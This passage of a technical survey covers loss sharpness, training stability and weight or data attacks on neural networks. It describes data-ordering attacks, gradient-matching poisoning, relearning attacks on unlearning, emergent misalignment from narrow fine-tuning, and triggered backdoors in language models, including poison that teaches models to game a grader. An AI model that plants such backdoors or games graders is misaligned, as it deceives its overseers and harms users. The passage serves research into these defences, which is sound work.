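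A move of length 0.1 can therefore raise the loss by about 0.01 in one version and 0.5 in the other. The two versions are the same function, so they generalize equally well. Dinh and colleagues also considered the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. They proved that in networks with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for every minimum, apart from degenerate cases, so it can't be used to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

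One reply is that training does not normally produce such lopsided networks. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples pathological and points to a comparison of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness measures predicted generalization best.

Another option is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling does not affect. Adaptive sharpness does this by letting each weight change in proportion to its size. In the two-weight example, the largest curvature is 2 for both versions when changes are measured relative to each weight's size. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also removes the effect of swapping hidden neurons, which reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes. It proves links between the resulting flatness, how smoothly the output changes with the input, and generalization.

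Adaptive sharpness addresses the rescaling objection, but it still does not reliably predict which networks generalize better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on larger and more recent networks. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness had either no clear relationship with test error or a negative one, meaning the flattest networks tended to do worst. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, the flatter ones consistently did worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. For 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation between sharpness and test error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

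The learning rate may explain why earlier results looked better. Larger training steps tend to produce flatter solutions. They can also improve generalization when a model is trained from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together. During fine-tuning, however, large steps can destroy useful features the model learned earlier, so flatter solutions become less accurate. In 200 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong correlation between flatness and generalization only among networks trained with the same kind of data augmentation (alterations of the training images). The correlation mostly disappeared when they compared all the networks.

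More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that sharpness did not reliably predict how well GPT-2, a small language model, generalized. It also found that among versions trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, the sharper ones had smaller gaps between training and test loss. Researchers also keep proposing new definitions of sharpness, such as the one in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025).

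SAM can still help even if the sharpness it minimizes is a poor predictor across networks. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether flatness can explain the benefit. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on inputs whose entries were +1 or −1, with the product of the first two entries as the correct answer. They measured sharpness as the sum of the curvatures in all directions, which SAM tends to minimize when it processes one example at a time.

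| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does the one SAM finds? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | yes | yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | yes, for suitable training data | yes |
| With bias | no | no |
| Simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

The failures come from memorization. A neuron with a bias can respond to one training example and nothing else. A network that gives every example its own neuron can be as flat as any perfect solution, yet with 30-entry inputs it gets all of the roughly one billion unseen cases wrong. In the last row, good and bad solutions were equally flat and SAM still found a good one, so something other than low sharpness must have led it there, though Wen and colleagues do not know what.

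Much of this dispute doesn't matter for weight attacks, because sharpness directly measures how much harm a change within the budget can do, whether or not it predicts performance on new data. In the two-weight example, an attacker who can make a change of length 0.1 finds the lopsided version about 50 times easier to damage. But rescaling doesn't help an attacker who flips bits in an 8-bit network, because the change from each flip grows in proportion to the layer's weights and the next layer cancels the difference.

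### How weight changes resemble input changes

SAM also makes networks somewhat harder to fool with altered photos, even though the trainer never alters a photo. A single linear layer shows why this might happen. The layer multiplies its incoming signal $x$ by its weights $W$. Adding $\Delta$ to the weights or $\delta$ to the signal gives

$$(W + \Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x \qquad\qquad W(x + \delta) = Wx + W\delta$$

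Changing a layer's weights $W$ by $\Delta$ gives the same output as changing its input $x$ by $\delta$ whenever $\Delta x = W\delta$. For example, a weight of 0.5 multiplied by an input of 4 gives 2. Raising the input by 0.4 gives 2.2, and so does raising the weight by 0.05. The later layers receive 2.2 either way, so a network that tolerates one change also tolerates the other.

For any change $\delta$ to a nonzero signal $x$, the weight change $\Delta = W\delta x^\top / \|x\|^2$ produces the same output. The match holds only for that signal, so the same $\Delta$ has a different effect on the next photo. An attacker who alters photos can choose a new $\delta$ for each one, so training against one shared weight change should give only partial protection against such attacks.

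The experiments in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) fit that expectation. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photos and under a weak version of AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
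| SAM, $r$ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Their headline comparison on CIFAR-100 is a rise from 3.4% with the Adam optimizer to 25.4% with SAM, but plain stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training in the table, already reaches 11.4%. SAM still more than doubles this without losing accuracy on unaltered photos. It also reduced the success rate of one word-altering attack on a small language classifier from 22.7% to 17.1%.

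SAM is a poor replacement for adversarial training if robustness matters much. When Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training with a much smaller limit on the changes to each photo, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 57.9% under attack and 74.3% on unaltered photos. Accuracy on unaltered photos was about two points lower than with ordinary training, but the network was more than twice as robust as one trained with SAM. Adding AWP to the adversarial training in the table raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 84.8% to 86.3% and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered photos.

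They also analyse a simple linear classifier with one reliable feature and many weak features that a small change to the input can reverse. Both adversarial training and SAM make the classifier rely more on the reliable feature. If each weak feature has an average strength of $\eta$, adversarial training with a limit of $\epsilon$ multiplies this reliance by $\eta/(\eta - \epsilon)$, while SAM with radius $r$ multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}r^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and both limits set to 0.05, the first factor is 2 and the second is about 1.002. The first limit applies to inputs and the second to weights, so equal values do not mean equal severity. Still, the toy model predicts a much weaker effect from SAM, which matches the experiments.

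Yu and colleagues found that large weight perturbations during training reduce robust accuracy, so tolerance to weight changes and tolerance to adversarial inputs can compete for a network's capacity. The two overlap when the perturbations are small, but training against one gives only limited protection against the other.

### Making unlearning harder to undo

Flattening the loss protects only the behaviour that the loss measures. A hijack barely changes the ordinary loss, so flattening that loss does not necessarily make a hijack harder. It may even widen the flat region in which a hijacker can change the weights unnoticed. To protect a particular behaviour, the trainer needs a loss that rises when that behaviour changes.

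Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied this idea to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a language model. Unlearning is often shallow. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on a few examples of the removed material, and much of the rest comes back. Fan and colleagues treat this as a weight perturbation and train against the worst one:

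$$\min_w \max_{\|v\| \le r} L_{\text{forget}}(w+v) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

The forget loss is high when the model still has the unwanted knowledge, so the worst weight perturbation $v$ is the one that best restores that knowledge. The retain loss keeps the model useful for everything else. One gradient step approximates the worst $v$, as in SAM.

Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight chat model, was tested on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25%. The table shows its accuracy after unlearning and after different amounts of fine-tuning on the removed material. Lower is better, because the aim is to keep that material removed. The last row shows the results when training used random noise instead of the worst-case weight change.

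| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| With random noise | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |

SAM slowed the relearning but did not prevent it. With 20 examples and one pass, most of the knowledge stayed hidden, but with 60 examples the model answered more than half of the questions correctly. Accuracy on general exam questions was slightly lower with SAM, at 42% compared with 44% without it. Random noise did better here than in Wu and colleagues' experiments on images, and with 40 examples it matched SAM. The benefit of noise mostly disappeared when fine-tuning went through the same 20 examples three times, while SAM's benefit held up better.

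SAM also helped when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to biology, such as news articles or school mathematics. It protected the model against prompts written to draw out the removed knowledge, which standard unlearning did not resist well. Since training had perturbed only the weights, this protection against prompts is consistent with the similarity between weight changes and input changes.

A trainer could try the same approach on a model's refusals, using a loss that measures how readily the model complies with harmful requests. Fan and colleagues tested only unlearning, so their results do not show how well the approach would work for refusals. A basic difficulty is that fine-tuning takes many steps and can move the weights well beyond the region the trainer has flattened. Fan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01, while in one of Chen and colleagues' runs, fine-tuning on harmful requests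 moved a model's weights by 0.071. Enlarging the radius can create another problem, because at 0.1 the perturbations interfered with the unlearning.

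## Does ordinary training ever move along the steep directions?

Gradient descent lowers the training loss, so whether it might make a harmful change to the weights depends largely on what that change does to the loss. Harmful directions in weight space are of three kinds:

- Loss-raising harmful directions make the network worse at its training task. Attacks that destroy accuracy use them, and gradient descent moves against them.
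- Loss-neutral harmful directions leave the training loss about the same. Backdoors use them, and gradient descent neither seeks nor avoids them.
- Loss-lowering harmful directions reduce the training loss but make the network worse in some way that the loss does not measure. They are loopholes in the objective, and gradient descent follows them if it can reach them.

Ordinary training often moves along the steep directions that raise the loss and ruin a network. Each step heads downhill, but it has a finite length and can overshoot.

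### How steep is too steep?

Consider a single direction with curvature $c$, along which the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is $cx$, so a training step of size $s$ gives

$$x \leftarrow x - s\,c\,x = (1 - sc)\,x$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1 - sc$, where $s$ is the step size and $c$ is the curvature. If $s$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 50, the factor is 0.5 and the error halves at each step. If $c$ is 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights cross the minimum and land half as far from it. If $c$ is 250, the factor is −1.5, so the weights land farther from the minimum at each step, and an error of 0.001 grows to more than 3 in 20 steps.

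Training diverges along any direction where the factor is below −1, which happens when the curvature is above $2/s$. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. The earlier example network, with a curvature of 1,000 along one direction, has a factor of −9 at this step size, so training could not have settled there. It would have needed a step size below 0.002.

### Training climbs to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training usually raises the largest curvature to the limit. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos with a step size of 0.01, computing each gradient from all the photos. The largest curvature rose to the limit, which is 200 for that step size. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little farther each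 time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

The swings would have grown forever if the loss had been exactly quadratic, but the loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, while the curvature hovered at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability and found it in a range of networks and tasks.

A second experiment shows that the step size was limiting the curvature. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a limit of 200, then cut the step size so that the limit became 300. The curvature immediately rose to the new limit. When they trained a VGG image classifier with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion, its largest curvature rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. They do not know why curvature tends to rise during training.

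Training can cross the limit and still converge, as a model with two weights shows. Its curvature is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, as in the earlier example of two weights multiplied together, so the valley's walls are much steeper in some places than in others. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a run that starts in a steep part with a step size of 0.95. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2.11.

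The swings push the weights towards the flatter part of the valley. At a distance $x$ from the valley floor the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, which is lower where the curvature $c$ is lower, so gradient descent also moves the weights along the valley towards lower curvature. This push is stronger when the swings are larger.

### The same edge in language models

Language models are harder to analyse because each training step uses only a batch of the text, and the usual optimizer, AdamW, in effect gives every weight its own step size. The limit is therefore no longer simply $2/s$. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge by simulation instead. At a saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, corrected for any downward curvature, and continued training on this simplified loss with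 different step sizes. In one example, the simulation was stable at the step size used in the real run but diverged at 1.2 times that.

They did this at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. Many runs were close to the edge for much of training, but training moved away from it when the batches were small or the step size had dropped enough. Runs whose step size was far too large went well beyond the edge and ended with a higher loss.

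*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) tracks curvature in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B. It measures how long a step in the current training direction can be before it raises the loss. By this measure, curvature fell early in training, then rose throughout the rest. The trainers were shrinking the step size all the while, which raises the limit on curvature. Training therefore does least to keep curvature down near its end, though the weights are also moving least by then.

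The edge of stability appears with more than one optimizer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimizer, in language models with up to a billion weights. A measure of curvature adapted to Muon again rose to a limit set by the step size. On a simple quadratic, successive steps reverse each other once a step no longer lowers the loss, but with Muon they did not necessarily do so.

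### Large gradients, little progress

Steep directions also take up much of the gradient. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) split the gradients of several image classifiers into a part along the steepest directions, counting one direction per class, and a part along all the others. Early in training, the steep part grew to nearly the whole gradient, even though a ten-class classifier has only ten such directions out of many thousands or millions. Together, the steep directions spanned roughly the same subspace for hundreds of steps, although individual directions sometimes rotated quickly within it. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly within this subspace.

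*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss stops falling when training starts normally and then moves only in the steep directions. If the steep part of every step is removed instead, the loss falls just as it does in normal training, even though most of the gradient is gone.

The network in the earlier example has a curvature of 1,000 along one direction and 0.1 along the rest. Suppose its weights are 0.01 from the minimum along the steep direction and 10 from it along one flat direction.

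| Direction | Distance from minimum | Gradient | Loss still to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Flat | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The gradient points almost entirely along the steep direction, but 99% of the remaining loss lies along the flat one. Small batches make this worse because each gives a slightly different gradient, which keeps pushing the weights off the valley floor before later steps bring them back. The weights therefore move back and forth along the steep direction with no net progress, while slow movement along the flat direction reduces the loss.

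*BSFA* (2025) similarly reports that rescaling the steep part of each step mainly affects stability, while rescaling the flat part affects how fast the network learns. The steep part is still useful. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* found that networks trained without it from the start often diverged at larger step sizes. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that fluctuations in steep directions help to reduce the steepness.

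### When the correction fails: loss spikes

Training sometimes moves the weights far enough in a steep direction to make the loss jump, which engineers call a loss spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, gives an unusually full count of these spikes. The largest model in the family has 375 billion weights and trained for 450,000 steps. The run that led to the final model contained 154 spikes, about one every 2,900 steps. Another 222 occurred in stretches of training that the engineers discarded by going back to an earlier checkpoint.

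Most of the loss spikes were short. In the first phase of training, half of the spikes that remained in the final run lasted four steps or fewer. But one discarded spike took the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps, and another took it to about 18. When the engineers resumed training from a checkpoint shortly before the second of these spikes, the loss usually jumped again at almost the same step. The run got past this point only after they went back about 3,500 steps, and more spikes followed a few hundred steps later.

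*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on another large language model, likewise found that narrow loss spikes did little harm. Wide ones could push a model's benchmark scores close to random guessing. So ordinary training can accidentally move a network to weights about as bad as an attacker would want. But the high loss makes the failure obvious, and later gradient updates or the engineers usually correct it.

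Some spikes are clearly failures of stability. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found seven spikes in a Transformer with 10 million weights, each occurring once the curvature along the gradient had stayed above the limit for a while. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. When the gradients shrink, this average falls and the steps become too large for the curvature. Making the average adapt faster reduced the number of spikes.

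*K2-Horizon*'s figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. In the one model whose step size shrank throughout training, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% in the models that kept a constant step size. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, it is still unclear whether spikes in large runs come from crossing the stability limit, jumping to a flatter place as in the two-weight model, or escaping a basin altogether.

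### Accidents in the hardware

Faulty chips provide another natural test because they change training unintentionally. A silent hardware error is a wrong result that the computer does not report. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such errors, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 faulty machines withdrawn from service by a cloud company. They trained identical models on these and on healthy machines, so any difference came from the faults.

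Some individual results were wrong by enormous factors, but the error in the whole gradient was at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. A gradient with an error that small still points in almost exactly the right direction (its cosine with the correct gradient is at least 0.998), so the step still goes downhill.

During pretraining, the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones, but the loss stayed nearly identical. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most faulty machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly sets training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the paths apart. Evidently, the weights can change a lot during training without affecting the loss.

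Fine-tuning was riskier. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks using faulty machines, and most of the resulting models were about as good as those from healthy machines. On one task, though, the loss spiked on three of the faulty machines. Two of the models recovered. On the third machine, the spike came near the end of the run, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model answered 91% correctly. Since the other two models recovered, more training might have repaired the third.

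Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately caused errors at much higher rates than real hardware does. In their first test, on a 60-million-weight model, only flips in the exponent bits had a measurable effect. Errors in computing the gradient did the most damage. The gradient's length is normally about 2, and some errors raised it to as much as $10^{19}$. Training code usually shortens such a gradient to a fixed length before using it, but that does not correct its direction.

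The faults that moved the weights farthest did not always raise the loss most. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the increase depends on which weights move. The error's location also mattered in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where errors in the forward calculation had lasting effects mainly when they hit the part of attention that determines which words the model attends to.

### Distance or direction?

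The stability limit still allows steep slopes. If the largest curvature is $2/s$, then at a minimum the worst change of length $e$ raises the loss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{s} \cdot e^2 = \frac{e^2}{s}$$

With a step size of 0.01, a chosen change of length 0.15 would raise the loss by 2.25, nearly the 2.3 loss of a classifier that guesses among ten classes. The actual loss surface is not exactly quadratic, but the estimate shows that a stable step size gives little protection against an attacker.

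Ordinary training moves weights at least as far as many attacks do. Adam typically moves each weight by no more than about the step size, so suppose it moves every weight by 0.0001 in each of 10,000 steps. Each weight would end up about 0.01 from where it started if the moves went up and down at random, and 1 away if they all went the same way. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for 45 times as many steps. Sun and colleagues ruined a translation model by changing every weight by 0.01 in the direction the gradient indicated, while random changes of that size hardly affected it.

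Fine-tuning is shorter, but it can also move the weights farther than a damaging change does. The harmful fine-tuning run by Chen, Wei and colleagues, described earlier, moved the weights by 0.071. Sun and colleagues estimated that a change of only 0.0005, chosen with the gradient, would raise another language model's loss by 0.044. The fine-tuning run moved the weights about 140 times as far and largely kept the model's other abilities. This ratio is only a rough guide because the models were different.

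Training can move the weights this far without wrecking the network because of the direction of its steps, which protects only what the loss measures. Kalra and colleagues showed this by taking training steps on one kind of text and measuring the loss on another. When OLMo-2 7B trained mostly on mathematics, the loss on general web text was about ten times as sensitive to the size of the step as the loss on other tasks. Larger steps that took the model out of its original basin gave the best scores in grade-school mathematics but lowered its scores on general exam questions. The same step lowered the loss on mathematics and raised it on web text. Mixing in 60% to 70% web text gave the best compromise.

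### What a stable step size leaves open

A stable step size rules out only extreme steepness in directions that raise the loss. It does not rule out extreme steepness in directions that leave the loss unchanged, because training can move along them without the loss gradient counteracting the movement.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model drifting along a loss-neutral direction until training fails. Adding the same number to the scores of all possible next words does not change the model's predictions, since only the differences between scores matter. The Adam optimizer tends to push the average score steadily away from zero. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but the common BF16 format keeps only about two or three significant digits, so it can distinguish scores of 10 and 11 but rounds 1,000 and 1,001 to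 the same number. In the experiments, the runs looked healthy for most of their length, but rounding errors in the output layer grew by orders of magnitude, and then the loss rose and never recovered. The runs stayed stable when that layer used 32-bit arithmetic.

Random drift is much less likely to produce a backdoor, because a backdoor needs a coordinated change to many weights. Suppose a network has 100 million weights and its weight vector has a length of 100. The backdoors that Garg and colleagues planted with a limit of 0.005 per weight required a change about 5% as long as the original weight vector, which would be 5 here. If the weights drifted at random by a total distance of 100, they would typically move only $100/\sqrt{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$ towards any particular backdoor, or one five-hundredth of the way. This doesn't prove safety, because there are many possible backdoors,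 but it suggests that a backdoor is unlikely to appear unless something pushes the weights consistently towards it.

Training does push the weights consistently along a direction that lowers the loss, and smaller steps do not remove this push. Cai and colleagues found that throughout language-model training the loss curves downward along some directions, though much more gently than it curves upward along the steepest ones. Suppose the curvature along one of these downward-curving directions is −10. With a step size of 0.01, the factor $1 - sc$ is 1.1, so any displacement grows by 10% per step. With a step size of 0.001, it grows by 1%. The smaller step size only slows the movement, which continues for as long as the loss keeps falling in that direction, whether the change improves the network or exploits a flaw in its objective.

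## Can data or a flawed objective point training at harmful weights?

Gradient descent lowers whatever loss the data and objective define. Someone who controls either may therefore be able to steer training towards harmful weights without editing them directly, and a trainer could do so by accident.

### Changing only the order of the data

Developers normally shuffle the training examples and feed them to the network in small batches, so that each batch's gradient roughly matches the gradient for the whole set. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who controls the shuffling can ruin a network without changing any example.

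Order matters because each step moves the weights before the trainer computes the next gradient. After one pass through the batches with step size $\eta$, the weights are approximately

$$w_1 - \eta\sum_{j} \nabla L_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j \nabla L_k$$

Here $w_1$ is the starting point, and $\nabla L_j$ and $H_j$ are the gradient and Hessian for batch $j$ at that point. Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, and high curvature makes it larger.

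The order of training batches can change the final weights, even in a network with a single weight. Suppose batch A has its lowest loss at 1, with a curvature of 10, and batch B has its lowest loss at −1, with a curvature of 2. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.05, one step on A and then one on B moves the weight to 0.35, while the reverse order moves it to 0.45.

In the attack, a small stand-in network trains on the same data. The attacker ranks the examples by the stand-in's loss and supplies them in an order such as lowest to highest. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 90.5% accuracy with random batches, but only 78% to 80% when whole batches were put in a harmful order. Sorting the individual examples into new batches cut the best accuracy to about 31%, which the network reached in the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting the data. Afterwards it did little better than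 guessing. Reordering whole batches made almost no difference to a classifier of news articles, so the effect depends on the task.

Sorting the training examples groups similar ones together, so each batch's gradient is a poor estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. A step that lowers the loss on its own batch can raise it on the rest of the data. An attacker can therefore arrange the batches so that gradient descent moves the weights in directions that raise the overall loss. One badly ordered pass through the data, the tenth, held a ResNet-18 back for more than 90 further passes.

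Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images with correct labels. The attack involves more than the reordering of data they describe, because the attacker also chooses which images the network sees and can repeat some. The attacker computes the gradient that mislabelled images with the trigger would produce, draws 300 random batches of clean images and uses the batch whose gradient is closest.

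Training on clean images in this way made a VGG16 network give the attacker's label to 91% of images carrying a flag-like trigger when the attacker could compute the network's own gradients, and to 56% when the gradients came from a stand-in network. The rate was 99.7% after training on openly mislabelled images with the trigger, and 11% after normal training. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. With a trigger made of nine white lines, the attack succeeded only 34% of the time, or 18% with the stand-in, so clean images are a limited substitute for poisoned ones.

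### Building data with an attacker's gradient

An attacker who can alter the training images slightly has much more control. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried to make a network misclassify one particular photo, for example by labelling a certain otter as a dog. The attacker can alter a small share of the training photos, too faintly to arouse suspicion. The altered photos keep their correct labels, and the attacker has no control over the training itself.

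Adding the otter photo to the training set with the label "dog" would do the job, but a person checking the data could spot it. The attacker instead alters some dog photos so that they push the weights in the direction that the mislabelled otter would:

$$\nabla_w L\big(f(x_t; w),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \approx \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_w L\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

On the left, $x_t$ is the otter photo and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label "dog". On the right are $P$ dog photos $x_i$ with small alterations $\Delta_i$ and their correct labels $y_i$. Gradients vary greatly in length during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. They take a network already trained on clean data, hold its weights fixed, and adjust the alterations to bring the cosine between the two gradients as close to 1 as possible.

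Matching the direction is enough because of what one training step does to the attacker's loss. If the trainer takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the training loss $L$, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{adv}} \cdot \nabla L = -\eta\, \|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|\, \|\nabla L\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. As long as the cosine is positive, a small enough step that lowers the training loss lowers the attacker's loss too. In a network trained on clean data, the cosine was consistently negative, so ordinary training was working against the attacker. With the altered photos it stayed positive throughout training, even though the attacker had matched the gradients at only one setting of the weights and the new network started from random ones.

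On CIFAR-10, the attackers altered 1% of the training photos by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, and 90% of newly trained ResNet-18s misclassified the chosen photo as planned. With a limit of 8 levels, the rate on a standard benchmark fell to 45%. The same altered photos worked on 36% of MobileNet-V2 networks but only 8% of VGG11 networks, so the attack depends partly on knowing the network's design. On ImageNet, altering one training photo in 2,000 by up to 8 levels caused the planned error in 80% of ResNet-18s. Computing the alterations took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

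Filtering out unusual photos did not help, because the network represented the altered photos much like the others. Adding noise to the gradients helped, but enough noise to reduce the attack's success rate below 15% also lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

Garg and colleagues had to edit weights directly to plant their backdoors. With poisoned data, the attacker never touches the weights. The trainer makes the harmful change while lowering the training loss as usual, because the poisoned data have turned a direction that raised the loss into one that lowers it. Someone still had to design the data to have that effect.

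### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training can also cause harm that nobody designed. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which are unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from losing a safeguard because the model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

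Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They could even cause it with a single rank-one adapter. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix $W$, which itself stays fixed. In a rank-one adapter, the addition is the product of two vectors:

$$(W + b\,a^\top)\,x = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

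The vector $a$ determines how strongly an input $x$ activates the adapter, and $b$ is the direction in which the adapter pushes the layer's output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training the adapter means adjusting 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter can change every weight in the matrix, but only in one coordinated pattern.

The size of the effect varies. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to between 1.75% and 5.25%, depending on the run and the stage of training. Four of the six uncertainty ranges included zero. An "educational" version of the data gave higher rates, from 4.5% to 8%. So narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's general behaviour without making most of its answers harmful.

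A model trained to write insecure code may also change in other ways because the narrow solution, which leaves everything else alone, is harder for training to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task to try to reach other minima. They found no strong run that behaved better in general with a similar or lower training loss. Soligo and colleagues (2026) stated their view in the title *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They looked for directions that avoid the broad effect by adding a loss based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another.

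A failed search does not prove that no well-behaved solutions exist, and Zhang and colleagues searched on only one task. But if a trainer has to add a second loss to keep the harm narrow, then lowering the first loss alone brings broad misbehaviour along with a real improvement on the training examples. The first loss does not reveal the misbehaviour because it measures only the code.

### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

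Whether a set of examples is harmful can also depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once clean examples were added.

In the main experiment, researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists, so the data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A new copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

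The extra training steps do not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Three other experiments gave similar results. In one, the poisoned examples named birds by terms that fell out of use after the 19th century, and the model began to answer like someone from that period. In another, the examples paired an instruction to do whatever passed the grader with answers that exploited a grading rule. In the third, the examples were handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and wrongly labelled as 7. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

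| Training data | Behaviour | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grader | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a patch | digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row shows the most worrying behaviour but the weakest effect. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same instruction, and the figures for the trained models are each run's highest rate. In this experiment, clean examples replaced poisoned ones, so the model became more misaligned after training on fewer bad examples.

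Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so either could account for the teacher's unusual habits. The task is a much larger feature of the prompt than the name, so a smaller change to the model is enough to tie the habits to the task, and training favours small changes. The habits then stay hidden on ordinary questions, which contain no number list. Clean examples contain the task without the habits, so once they are in the training data, tying the habits to the task raises the loss and only the name fits all the data.

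In their model, the share of the teacher's behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

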